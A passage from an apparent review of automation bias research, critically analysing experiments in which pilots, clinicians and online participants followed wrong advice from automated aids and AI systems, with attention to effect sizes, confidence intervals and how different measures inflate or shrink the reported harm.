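Lyell and colleagues also report that wrong alerts increased prescribing errors by 86.6%. This figure includes slips unrelated to the alerts, such as copying mistakes, and is based on raw totals from unequal numbers of cases (356 with wrong alerts, 324 with none). Per case, the increase is about 70%.

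The researchers told the students that the alerts were "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong. Half of the cases with alerts had wrong ones, so the students could reasonably have expected better alerts than they got. However, the researchers had also clearly told them to always check the alerts against an authoritative drug reference built into the system. The students were inexperienced, with only 6% having any training in electronic prescribing, and their errors harmed nobody. Lyell and colleagues say the experiment cannot show how often such errors happen in hospitals.

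In further work on prescribing, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people spent a smaller share of their time viewing the reference information when they had alerts. When the alerts were wrong, those who checked less made more errors.

### The attention account

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency and automation bias to overlapping processes of attention. Manual tasks compete with automated ones for a person's limited attention. An operator who is busy steering looks less often at the automated system and misses a failure that occurs between looks. A person using a decision aid pays less attention to other sources of information, and so lacks the information to catch a wrong directive or a missing warning. How strongly this happens depends on the person, the situation and the automation.

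Much of the evidence fits the explanation that automation shifts people's attention from monitoring to their other tasks. Parasuraman's participants caught the failures when they had nothing else to do, and both Manzey's group and Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people who made errors had checked less. One of Skitka's results fits less well. Students with the aid did not steer significantly better than the others, as they should have if the aid had shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick. They didn't find the work easier either. Perhaps they did not redirect the attention they saved to any other task.

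A lapse of attention could also explain errors made by people who looked at a gauge, since someone can look without taking in the reading. But if looking and not looking can both count as lapses, this explanation risks the circularity that Dekker and Hollnagel found in the concept of complacency. To avoid that, researchers would need to measure attention separately, for example by stopping the simulation and asking what the gauge showed.

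### Several tasks at once, or one task that is hard to check

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the literature and found automation bias even when people had only a single task. After the 1993 experiments, many researchers had come to believe that it arises only when people have several tasks to do at once. The single-task cases typically involved diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and the aid's output was complex to verify. For example, a doctor judging whether a drug is safe for a patient has to compare it with the patient's other drugs, illnesses, allergies and test results, whereas someone monitoring a gauge can see at a glance whether the needle is in the red zone.

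The prescribing experiment supports half of this argument. Its participants made many errors without a competing manual task such as steering an aircraft, so such a task is not necessary. The experiment also tried to vary complexity directly, using simple cases with six pieces of information and three medicines, and complex ones with 17 pieces and eight medicines. With wrong alerts, students missed 79% of the harmful medicines in the simple cases and 75% in the complex ones. Without alerts they missed 46% and 48%, which suggests that the extra information had not made the task much harder. Lyell and colleagues draw the same conclusion and treat the effect of complexity as an open question.

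They contrast their result with a 2007 monitoring study by Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo. Some displays in that study were gauges with the danger zones marked. Others showed raw numbers, and participants had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading. Participants did worse on the more demanding displays.

Interruptions made no difference to the prescribing errors, but that comparison is flawed because the cases left in it were not a random selection. The interruption appeared while a student was viewing drug information, and the researchers excluded cases in which it never appeared, so cases in which the student never consulted the reference were the most likely to be excluded. This removed 36 of the 120 cases without alerts but only 4 of the 120 with wrong alerts.

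The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile. Checking an aid takes attention, and it is harder when other tasks are waiting or the check itself is laborious. The participants in 1993 who had only gauges to watch had no other tasks waiting, and their check was easy. On this view, the number of tasks matters only as one source of load, which is close to what Lyell and Coiera conclude. A proper test would vary the number of tasks and the difficulty of checking in the same experiment. Researchers would also need a rule for counting tasks, because prescribing eight medicines while answering alerts and consulting a reference could be called one task or several.

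### What a few failures can show

Researchers have good reason to stage few failures. An aid that is often wrong no longer resembles the reliable aids they want to study, and participants who notice a failure may start checking the aid more. The first failure is therefore the most realistic, and each participant can experience it only once.

Estimates based on one failure per person are imprecise when samples are small. If 25 people each encounter one failure and 14 of them make an error, the error rate is roughly 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 75%. Comparisons between groups are even less precise. With 12 people in each group, one failure per person and an error rate of 50% in both, the interval for the difference would extend about 40 points in either direction.

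Exposing each person to more automation failures makes the estimate more precise, but by less than the number of observations suggests, because one person's responses resemble each other. The 39 students in Skitka's study received 234 wrong directives in total and followed 65% of them. If these observations were independent, the 95% interval would run from 59% to 71%. Allowing for differences between students widens it to about 56% to 75%.

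All these intervals concern the people. They answer the question of what would happen if other, similar people met the same failures. Safety policy also needs to know what the same people would do with other failures, and for that the sample size is the number of different failures. If n people each meet the same k failures, the variance of the average error rate is approximately

s²/k + r/(nk)

where s is the standard deviation of the true error rate from one failure to another, and r is the remaining chance variation in single responses. Recruiting more people shrinks only the second term. The table assumes an average error rate of 55% and a value for s of 20 percentage points, and it ignores lasting differences between people, which would widen the margins for small groups.

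| People | Different failures | 95% margin of error for failures in general |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | ±43 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | ±39 points |
| 25 | 6 | ±18 points |
| 25 | 20 | ±10 points |

Adding five more failures improves the estimate more than recruiting a hundred times as many participants. The false engine fire is an extreme case. If all 25 pilots had shut down the engine, the interval for similar pilots facing the same warning would be narrow, from 86% to 100%, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how they would respond to a false fuel warning or a wrong heading.

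The value of 20 points is only an illustration, but error rates differ from failure to failure. In the prescribing experiment, students missed 57 wrong drugs when there were no alerts and 116 when the alerts were wrong. Missed dangerous interactions rose from 28 to 60, but missed dose errors rose only from 55 to 72. Because the allocation was random, each type of error should have come up about equally often with and without alerts. The experiment used only nine patients, so there were only a handful of cases of each type, and the ranking may not hold for other cases. Lyell and colleagues used a statistical test that compares the same people under two conditions. It allows for the sampling of students but treats the nine patients as the only ones of interest.

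Even the margins in the table are optimistic, because they are valid only if researchers pick failures at random from all those an aid might produce, and researchers instead pick failures they can score. Lyell and colleagues chose prescribing errors that were unambiguous and severe, and Skitka made sure that an accurate gauge or map contradicted every wrong directive. These choices make it easier to tell when participants were wrong, but they may also make the failures easier to catch than the ambiguous ones that occur at work. If so, the experiments understate the problem. The engine fire scenario may overstate it, since few warnings demand such immediate action.

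### Which results other teams have repeated

Nearly all replications in this literature are conceptual, meaning that they look for the same effect in a different task. A direct replication would repeat the same task, failures and comparison with new participants.

| Result | Repeated by the same group | Repeated by an independent team |
|---|---|---|
| People miss more when an aid is silent than when they have no aid | Skitka's report refers to repeated replications | Lyell and colleagues, in prescribing |
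| People follow wrong directives although accurate information is available | Yes, with students and with pilots | Manzey's group, in process control; Lyell and colleagues, in prescribing |
| People who check less make more commission errors | Yes, by Manzey's group | Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi, in prescribing |
| Some people err after looking at all the information they need | Yes, by Manzey's group | No clear case |
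| Pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning and recall confirming signs that were absent | Yes, in 2001 | No clear case |

The first three results are the most secure because they appear in different countries, tasks and decades. Studies of clinicians, which Lyell and colleagues also cite, add further support. The experiments show that the errors occur and that an aid can cause them. The error rates vary, as expected with such different tasks.

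The 1993 monitoring result is harder to assess. Nasrin Bagheri and Greg Jamieson in 2004, and later Bailey and Scerbo, also studied how people catch an automated system's failures, so missed failures are not peculiar to one laboratory. But Bailey and Scerbo compared simple and demanding displays, which is a different test from Parasuraman's comparison of constant and variable reliability.

A null result is easier to dismiss in a conceptual replication than in a direct one. Researchers can say that the new task was too easy or that the participants weren't busy enough, yet they count a positive result as support. In the dispute over single tasks, for example, researchers for years treated the 1993 null result as a boundary of the effect rather than as evidence against it. Lyell and Coiera also found that few studies tested automation bias statistically against a control condition, so there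 is less support than the number of studies suggests. Skitka's experiment is a good candidate for a direct replication because it needs only students, a desktop simulation and a group without the aid. A new team could also add different failures to the original twelve.

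## Experiments that give clinicians wrong AI advice

The prescribing experiment compared wrong alerts with both right alerts and no alerts. Many experiments on medical AI make only one of these comparisons, including the one with the most dramatic result, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the researchers had simulated the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

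When the AI suggested the correct grade, radiologists at every level of experience gave that grade about 80% of the time. When it suggested a wrong one, accuracy was 19.8% among 11 radiologists averaging five months of experience reading mammograms, 24.8% among 11 averaging 13 months, and 45.5% among five averaging nearly 11 years.

The radiologists' drop of 37 to 60 percentage points combines the harm done by wrong suggestions with the loss of the help that right ones gave. These two effects can't be separated because the radiologists graded no images without suggestions, a limitation that the researchers acknowledge, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. In the prescribing experiment, the same comparison gives a gap of 70 points in missed harmful medicines, of which only 29 were harm from wrong advice. Each radiologist also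 saw each mammography image only once, so the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder.

### Whether the radiologists should have known better

The formula for deciding between one's own answer and an AI's gives a rough idea of how much trust was reasonable, although it assumes a yes/no question and BI-RADS has several grades. Suppose a radiologist who is right 80% of the time recognises that the first ten suggestions were correct. Because the record is so short, a cautious estimate of the AI's accuracy adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, giving 11 out of 12, or 92%. The AI would then be right in about 73% of disagreements, so the radiologist has some reason to side with it. But only 70% of the suggestions for the next 40 images were right. At that accuracy, the AI is right in 37% of disagreements, and the radiologist should usually overrule it.

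The 80% figure probably overstates the beginners' own skill, since it comes from images for which they were shown the right answer. Their median rating was two out of ten for their own skill and nine for the AI. If a beginner working alone would have been right half the time, they would have done better by following an AI with 70% accuracy, even after it started making mistakes.

A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have graded 28 of the 40 images correctly, or 70%. If the radiologists' accuracy with correct suggestions was the same on these 40 images as overall, the beginners scored about 62%, the middle group 64% and the most experienced 71%. The beginners lost points both by accepting wrong grades and by rejecting about a fifth of the right ones.

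In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI's error rate in the experiment was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't show how large the effect is in routine screening. A more basic problem is that the experiment had no comparison with unaided readings, so the size of the harm is unknown even in the laboratory.

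### Harm measured against unaided work

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested clinicians both with and without AI. The participants, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with AI predictions, some of which came from systematically biased models.

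Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, from 73.0% to 61.7%. Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised it by 4.4 points. The 11.3-point drop is the best estimate of harm among these experiments because the sample is large and the comparison is with clinicians' own unaided work. It may understate the effect of a plainly wrong diagnosis, because the score pools three judgments for each patient and a model biased about one disease can still be right about the other two.

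Jabbour and colleagues had randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see explanations of the AI's predictions, which might have exposed the bias. The explanations did not undo the loss of accuracy. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 257 medical students made 15 diagnostic decisions each. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Khanna's team attributes this to explanations being equally persuasive whether or not the advice is good. Because the AI was right 73% of the time, explanations still raised accuracy by about 3.3 points overall. On these figures, they would lower overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than 56% of cases.

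A smaller eye-tracking study, which Sánchez reviews, also compared readers with themselves. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. Where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% unaided. This 32-point increase in omission errors falls between the 29 points in prescribing and the 38 in Skitka's flight simulation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. That fits the attention account of automation bias better than the idea that readers saw the cancers and deferred to the AI. But the study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

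The other experiment tested the opposite error, in which the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when working alone but only 7 of 30 with the AI. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group made 30 readings, which means three readers and ten scans, so the very experienced result rests on three people. The count also fell whenever a reader moved one step up the scale from "unremarkable", which did not necessarily mean diagnosing an aneurysm.

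### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. Everyone diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations were error-free, while the other's contained serious errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

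Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the flawed group's recommendations were sound. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the 14-point raw gap in leading diagnoses would be about 29 points on the three cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the gap on those cases would be about 41 points among those who consulted it.

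As in the mammography experiment, these gaps are between wrong advice and right advice. No group worked without ChatGPT, so some of the difference may come from the flawed group missing out on help. The trial also had no group of untrained physicians, so we can't tell whether the course helped. The three planted errors are a small sample of the mistakes a chatbot can make. If the spread between failures is 20 percentage points, as assumed in the earlier table on simulators, three errors would leave a margin of about ±23 points on the error rate for chatbot mistakes in general, however many physicians took part.

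A larger trial with the same design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy and gave both groups flawed recommendations, so it doesn't replicate the finding of harm.

### Clinicians who answer before seeing the AI

Reported automation bias is much lower in experiments that record clinicians' own answers before showing them AI advice. The 7% in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues is 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right. The paper doesn't report how many estimates came with wrong advice. If the AI had been wrong on 5 of the 20 images, or 140 estimates, and the experts had initially been right on 80% of those, the same 38 changes would be 34% of the initially correct estimates that came with wrong advice.

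This experiment used a real AI that made its own mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others, partly because some came from different collections than its training images. Rosbach's team judged an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum for a certain genetic test. By that standard, the AI did slightly more harm than good. But it reduced the experts' average error in estimating the percentage from about 14 percentage points to 12.

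The experts made their estimates with AI two weeks after their first ones, so that they would not remember their earlier answers. But pathologists' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells vary widely, and someone who says 27% one week might say 23% a fortnight later without any advice. No group estimated twice without AI, so some of the changes, both harmful and helpful, may not have been caused by the AI.

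Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, avoid this problem by asking for the second answer straight after the advice. They pooled six diagnostic simulations in which 314 professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy images. The simulated AI was right about 80% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 28% of the time, ranging from 13% for the knee scans to 44% for the X-rays.

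Cabitza's team measures automation bias by comparing how often clinicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. They express this as a log-odds ratio, where zero means the two were equally common. The pooled value is −1.5 in the paper's table and −1.83 in its text, either of which implies that clinicians switched roughly 15% to 20% of the time. Participants who were wrong at first accepted right advice only about a third of the time. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that clinicians' reluctance to use good advice is a more common problem than automation bias, at least in this kind of workflow.

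A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, gives that conclusion some support. Fifty physicians diagnosed complex written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians evidently left much of its good advice unused, although the trial did not establish why.

Committing to an answer may make people more reluctant to change it. If so, the low switch rates in these simulations reflect both the clinicians' judgment and the fact that they answered before seeing the AI's advice. The rates then can't be generalized to software that displays its answer together with the image.

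### Labels contradicted by patients' recoveries

In the experiments described so far, participants had little feedback from which to learn that the AI was unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that provided such feedback. A total of 223 people recruited online, who said they were physicians, decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 fictitious patients and immediately saw whether that patient recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

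| | Highly sensitive label | Less sensitive label | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Experiment 1: judged effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: judged effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. The label led a typical participant to treat about ten fewer of the 30 patients marked as less sensitive, so about five fewer of them recovered. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug.

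Vinas's team concludes that the physicians failed to learn from evidence against the AI, but that evidence was weaker than it sounds. A typical participant in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. Even if the true recovery rates were identical, chance would often produce a gap of 20 percentage points between groups of that size, and occasionally one of 28. Someone who began by trusting the labels therefore had no strong reason to stop. Vinas and colleagues accept that participants may have been deferring sensibly to the system in an unfamiliar situation, and note that nobody told the participants whether the system had been validated.

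Believing that the useless drug worked is a clearer mistake, but the experiment can't show that the AI caused it, because no group treated patients without labels. People readily overrate a treatment when most patients get better anyway. The AI may account for the 20-point difference between the two labels, but labels from any source might have had the same effect. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among internet users who weren't explicitly told that the labels came from an AI.

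### How much of the spread comes from the measure

| Study | Participants | AI | Wrong advice | What it measures | Preregistered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Simulated | 12 of 40, after 10 right | Accuracy with wrong and right suggestions | Unclear | 20–46% against about 80% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Standard and biased models | Some of 6 predictions | Accuracy with biased AI and unaided | Unclear | 62% against 73% |
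| Qazi and colleagues | 44 AI-trained physicians | ChatGPT-4o with planted errors | 3 of 6 | Reasoning score with flawed and error-free advice | Yes | 73% against 85% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Real | The AI's own errors | Right answers overturned, out of all estimates | None mentioned | 7% |
| Cabitza and colleagues | 314 medical professionals | Simulated | About 20% | Odds of giving up a right answer | None mentioned | Switch rate of about 15–20% |
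| Vinas and colleagues | 223 self-reported physicians | Simulated | All labels meaningless | Share of patients treated, by label | Yes | 89% against 56%; 78% against 37% |

The main results in this table differ partly because they are different quantities. For example, suppose that clinicians answer yes/no questions and are right 70% of the time unaided. They give up 40% of their right answers when the AI is wrong, and correct 60% of their wrong answers when the AI is right. Their accuracy is then 42% with wrong advice and 88% with right advice. The next table reports this same behaviour in six ways.

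| Way of reporting | Similar to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers overturned ÷ all cases, if the AI is wrong on a quarter of them | Rosbach and colleagues | 7% |
| Drop in average score when half the advice is wrong, compared with all right | Qazi and colleagues | 23 points |
| Drop from unaided accuracy | Jabbour and colleagues | 28 points |
| Switch rate | Cabitza and colleagues | 40% |
| Drop from accuracy with right advice | Dratsch and colleagues | 46 points |
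| Follow rate | The breast-imaging simulation described below | 58% |

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* uses the last measure. This breast-imaging simulation counted any match with the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias.

Since the same behaviour can produce both 7% and 58%, the choice of measure could explain most of the gap between the pathology result and the others. It can't explain all the remaining differences. Where researchers recorded unaided accuracy, the loss can be expressed as a share of the answers clinicians got right on their own.

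| Task and readers | Right unaided | Right with wrong or missing advice | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, very experienced | 63% | 63% | 0% |
| Respiratory failure, hospital clinicians | 73% | 62% | 15% |
| Brain scans, moderately experienced | 60% | 47% | 22% |
| Cancers the AI missed, screening readers | 71% | 39% | 45% |
| Harmful medicines not flagged, medical students | 51% | 22% | 57% |
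| Brain scans, inexperienced | 63% | 23% | 63% |

The range from 0% to 63% on a common scale is too wide to be explained by how the figures were calculated. Some of the variation is chance, since the brain-scan groups had three readers each. Some probably reflects the experiments' designs, including how wrong the advice was and how hard it was to check. The table omits the mammography experiment because its readers' accuracy without AI is unknown. The beginners lost 60% of their right answers if they would have graded half of the 12 images correctly on their own, and 75% if they would have graded 80% correctly.

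The share of wrong advice also varies with study design, from about 20% in Cabitza's simulations to half in Qazi's trial. The AI's list of possible diagnoses also omitted the right one in half of the cases in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a Japanese trial with 22 physicians. A high error rate may make clinicians follow each error less often than they would at work, but it also exposes them to many more errors per hundred cases than an accurate system would.

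### Where the experiments agree

Wrong advice lowered average accuracy in every experiment here that compared clinicians with their own unaided work on cases where the AI erred. The three very experienced readers in the aneurysm experiment were the only group whose accuracy didn't fall. The tasks and types of error differ enough that one badly designed study can't be responsible for the whole pattern. Experiments without an unaided comparison are consistent with this pattern but provide weaker evidence for it. Like the simulator studies, these experiments are conceptual replications.

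The size of the loss is far less certain. The 11-point loss in Jabbour comes from the largest sample, but it applies to written cases and one kind of biased model. The larger losses come from image-reading studies with ten or fewer readers. An average of these results would not describe any actual setting.

Experience seems to protect image readers from wrong AI advice, though how much is unclear. In the mammography experiment, the five veterans were right more than twice as often as the beginners when the AI was wrong. The experiment had no unaided readings, so it can't show whether the veterans resisted the AI better or were just better at reading mammograms. Scores were similar when the AI was correct, but a correct suggestion can hide a beginner's lack of skill. The aneurysm results do separate skill from resistance, because all three groups did about equally well unaided, but each group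 had only three readers.

The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15. This measure covers good advice as well as bad, so the more experienced pathologists may have been more stubborn rather than better at spotting bad advice. Only two of the 28 participants had less than five years' experience. In Vinas's experiments, being a doctor did not visibly protect participants from wrong advice, but the disease and the drug were invented, so medical knowledge was of little use.

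Evidence on time pressure is even more limited and comes mainly from the pathology experiment, in which half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The experts made 19 harmful changes in each condition. But they moved further towards the AI's estimates under time pressure, with average reliance rising from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference.

Rosbach and colleagues also report that time pressure made automation bias more severe. Their evidence is that estimates after harmful changes were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But there were only 19 cases in each condition, and they varied widely. Even if the cases are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 21 points, so the result is compatible with no effect. Earlier studies that the paper cites disagree about whether people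 rely more or less on automation when time is short. A countdown on each image also differs from a pathologist's working day, in which the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting.

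## Experiments outside medicine, from image recognition to chatbots

The medical experiments were mostly small, and several had fewer than thirty participants. Researchers who recruit the general public online can test thousands of people, and they preregister more often. Large samples and preregistration reduce the risk that a finding reflects chance or a convenient choice of measure, but they don't increase the number of different AI failures tested. In some of the largest online experiments, every participant answered the same six or seven questions.

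### Film questions chosen so that the AI would fail

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Every participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Randomly chosen participants could also see answers from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online so that the model would produce made-up answers, which it nearly always did.

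In the first experiment, the live AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. The second directly replicated the first but used recorded answers. The last three added a condition in which participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared without participants requesting it. The table gives the results where no money was at stake.

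| Experiment | People in total | "I don't know", without and with AI | Right answers, without and with AI | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36%, 6% | – | Yes |
| 1b | 310 | 44%, 3% | – | No (direct replication) |
| 2 | 812 | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% | Yes |
| 3 | 843 | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% | Yes |
| 4 | 853 | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% | Yes |

In the pooled data from the last three experiments, access to AI cut accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2%. Average confidence, measured only in Experiment 2, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

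The news report *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) combines these changes in accuracy and confidence with the fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, although the three results come from different experiments. In the experiment that measured confidence, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. The rate with AI was always close to zero, so the size of the fall depended mainly on how readily people without AI admitted they didn't know.

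Wrong answers rose by more than accuracy fell. In Experiment 3 they rose from 41% of all answers to 88%. Of that 47-point increase, 30 points correspond to fewer "I don't know" answers and 17 to fewer right ones. People with AI attempted more questions and still got fewer right, so the AI's answers must have replaced some right answers they would have given without it. Choosing questions that the AI gets wrong is a good way to show this, because right answers from the AI would otherwise offset the loss.

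But the choice of questions also largely determines how far accuracy falls. Of the 18 recorded AI answers, one matches the researchers' answer key (a green turtle) and another partly does (a white football kit, but with blue trim instead of red). Someone who copied the AI every time would therefore score between 6% and 11%, and participants scored about the same, at 9%. That figure mainly measures the AI's accuracy on six questions chosen to make it fail. In July 2026 the researchers asked three newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions, and most of the answers were right. With one of those models, the experiment would probably have found that AI made people more accurate.

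Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the AI was usually wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This argument relies on hindsight, because participants had no obvious way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Where no money was at stake, a wrong answer carried no penalty, so any answer with some chance of being right was worth giving. With ten cents to win or lose, participants should have answered whenever they thought the AI's answer was more likely right than wrong. In the money conditions of Experiments 3 and 4, AI still cut "I don't know" answers from about 40% to between 7% and 8%.

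The confidence ratings are harder to excuse. People without AI often said they didn't know even when there was no penalty for guessing, so many were evidently trying to report what they knew. People with AI rated their confidence at 76 on average but were right only 10% of the time. That is a large error, though it may have been reasonable for people who had found chatbots to be usually right.

The researchers say it remains untested whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much with an AI that is usually right. The drop would probably be similar, since participants could not easily tell how accurate this AI was, but most of the answers replacing "I don't know" would then be correct. All five experiments used the same six questions, so applying the result to questions in general carries a margin of error of about ±16 points, under the same assumption as in the earlier table on simulators.

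### "Cognitive surrender" on reasoning puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They tested it on a total of 1,372 people in three preregistered experiments and a small additional sample. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

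Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions randomly made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 worked without it.

| First experiment | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | 54% | 53% |
| Gave its answer, if they opened it | 93% | 80% |
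| Accuracy with access, opened or not | 71% | 32% |
| Accuracy without access | 46% | 46% |

The 80% follow rate covers only the puzzles on which people chose to open the chatbot, and they may have done so mainly when they were stuck. Across all puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, people opened it and gave that answer about 42% of the time. Many of them would have given the same answer without the chatbot, because it was the tempting one. People without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

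Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, from 45.8% to 31.5%. If the whole loss fell on the puzzles where people opened the chatbot, and they would otherwise have done as well on these as on the rest, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. That is a substantial harm, but about a third of what one might infer from the 80% figure.

Shaw and Nave's main effect size, a Cohen's h of 0.81, compares accuracy when the chatbot was right with accuracy when it was wrong. Like the gap in the mammography experiment, it combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. The benefit accounts for 25 points of the 39.5-point difference. People with access to the chatbot averaged about 51%, or 5 points more than people without it, even though it was wrong about half the time. If right and wrong advice continued to have the same effects,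 access would improve average scores as long as the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time.

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not always irrational. The chatbot's errors were random and therefore independent of the participants' own, so the earlier formula for disagreements applies fairly well. If a participant is right 46% of the time and the chatbot half the time, the chatbot is right in 54% of their disagreements. An average participant who had no way to check the chatbot's answers would therefore have done no worse by following them.

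But these puzzles are easy to check. If the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two cost $1.20, which contradicts the question. Someone who accepts the chatbot's answer without doing this sum shows what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. In the first experiment, participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed the wrong answers less often, as we would expect if resisting a wrong answer depended on being able to check it.

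The experiments don't show how many people accepted an answer without thinking. Shaw and Nave count a case as surrender if someone opened the chatbot and gave its wrong answer. This happened in 73% of the cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, and in 58% when participants received payment and feedback. Someone who had already thought of the same wrong answer and asked the chatbot to confirm it would also count as having surrendered. Recording a first answer would separate these people from those who simply copied, but it might also make participants think harder.

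The test itself has also drawn criticism. Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, argues that poor scores may come from rational processes, in which case a wrong answer is weak evidence that someone failed to reflect. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) points out that the classic items have become too familiar. People who remember the right answer can reject a chatbot's wrong answer without reflecting, so familiarity might make the effect look smaller than it is. Marcoccia and colleagues add that Shaw and Nave didn't measure whether people would rather give no answer.

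According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The experiments can't establish this. They show that people open a chatbot on about half of seven puzzles when researchers place one beside each puzzle, which is weak evidence of how often AI shapes decisions elsewhere.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

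*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, a preregistered survey of about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most of the ten rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and made its advice right or wrong at random.

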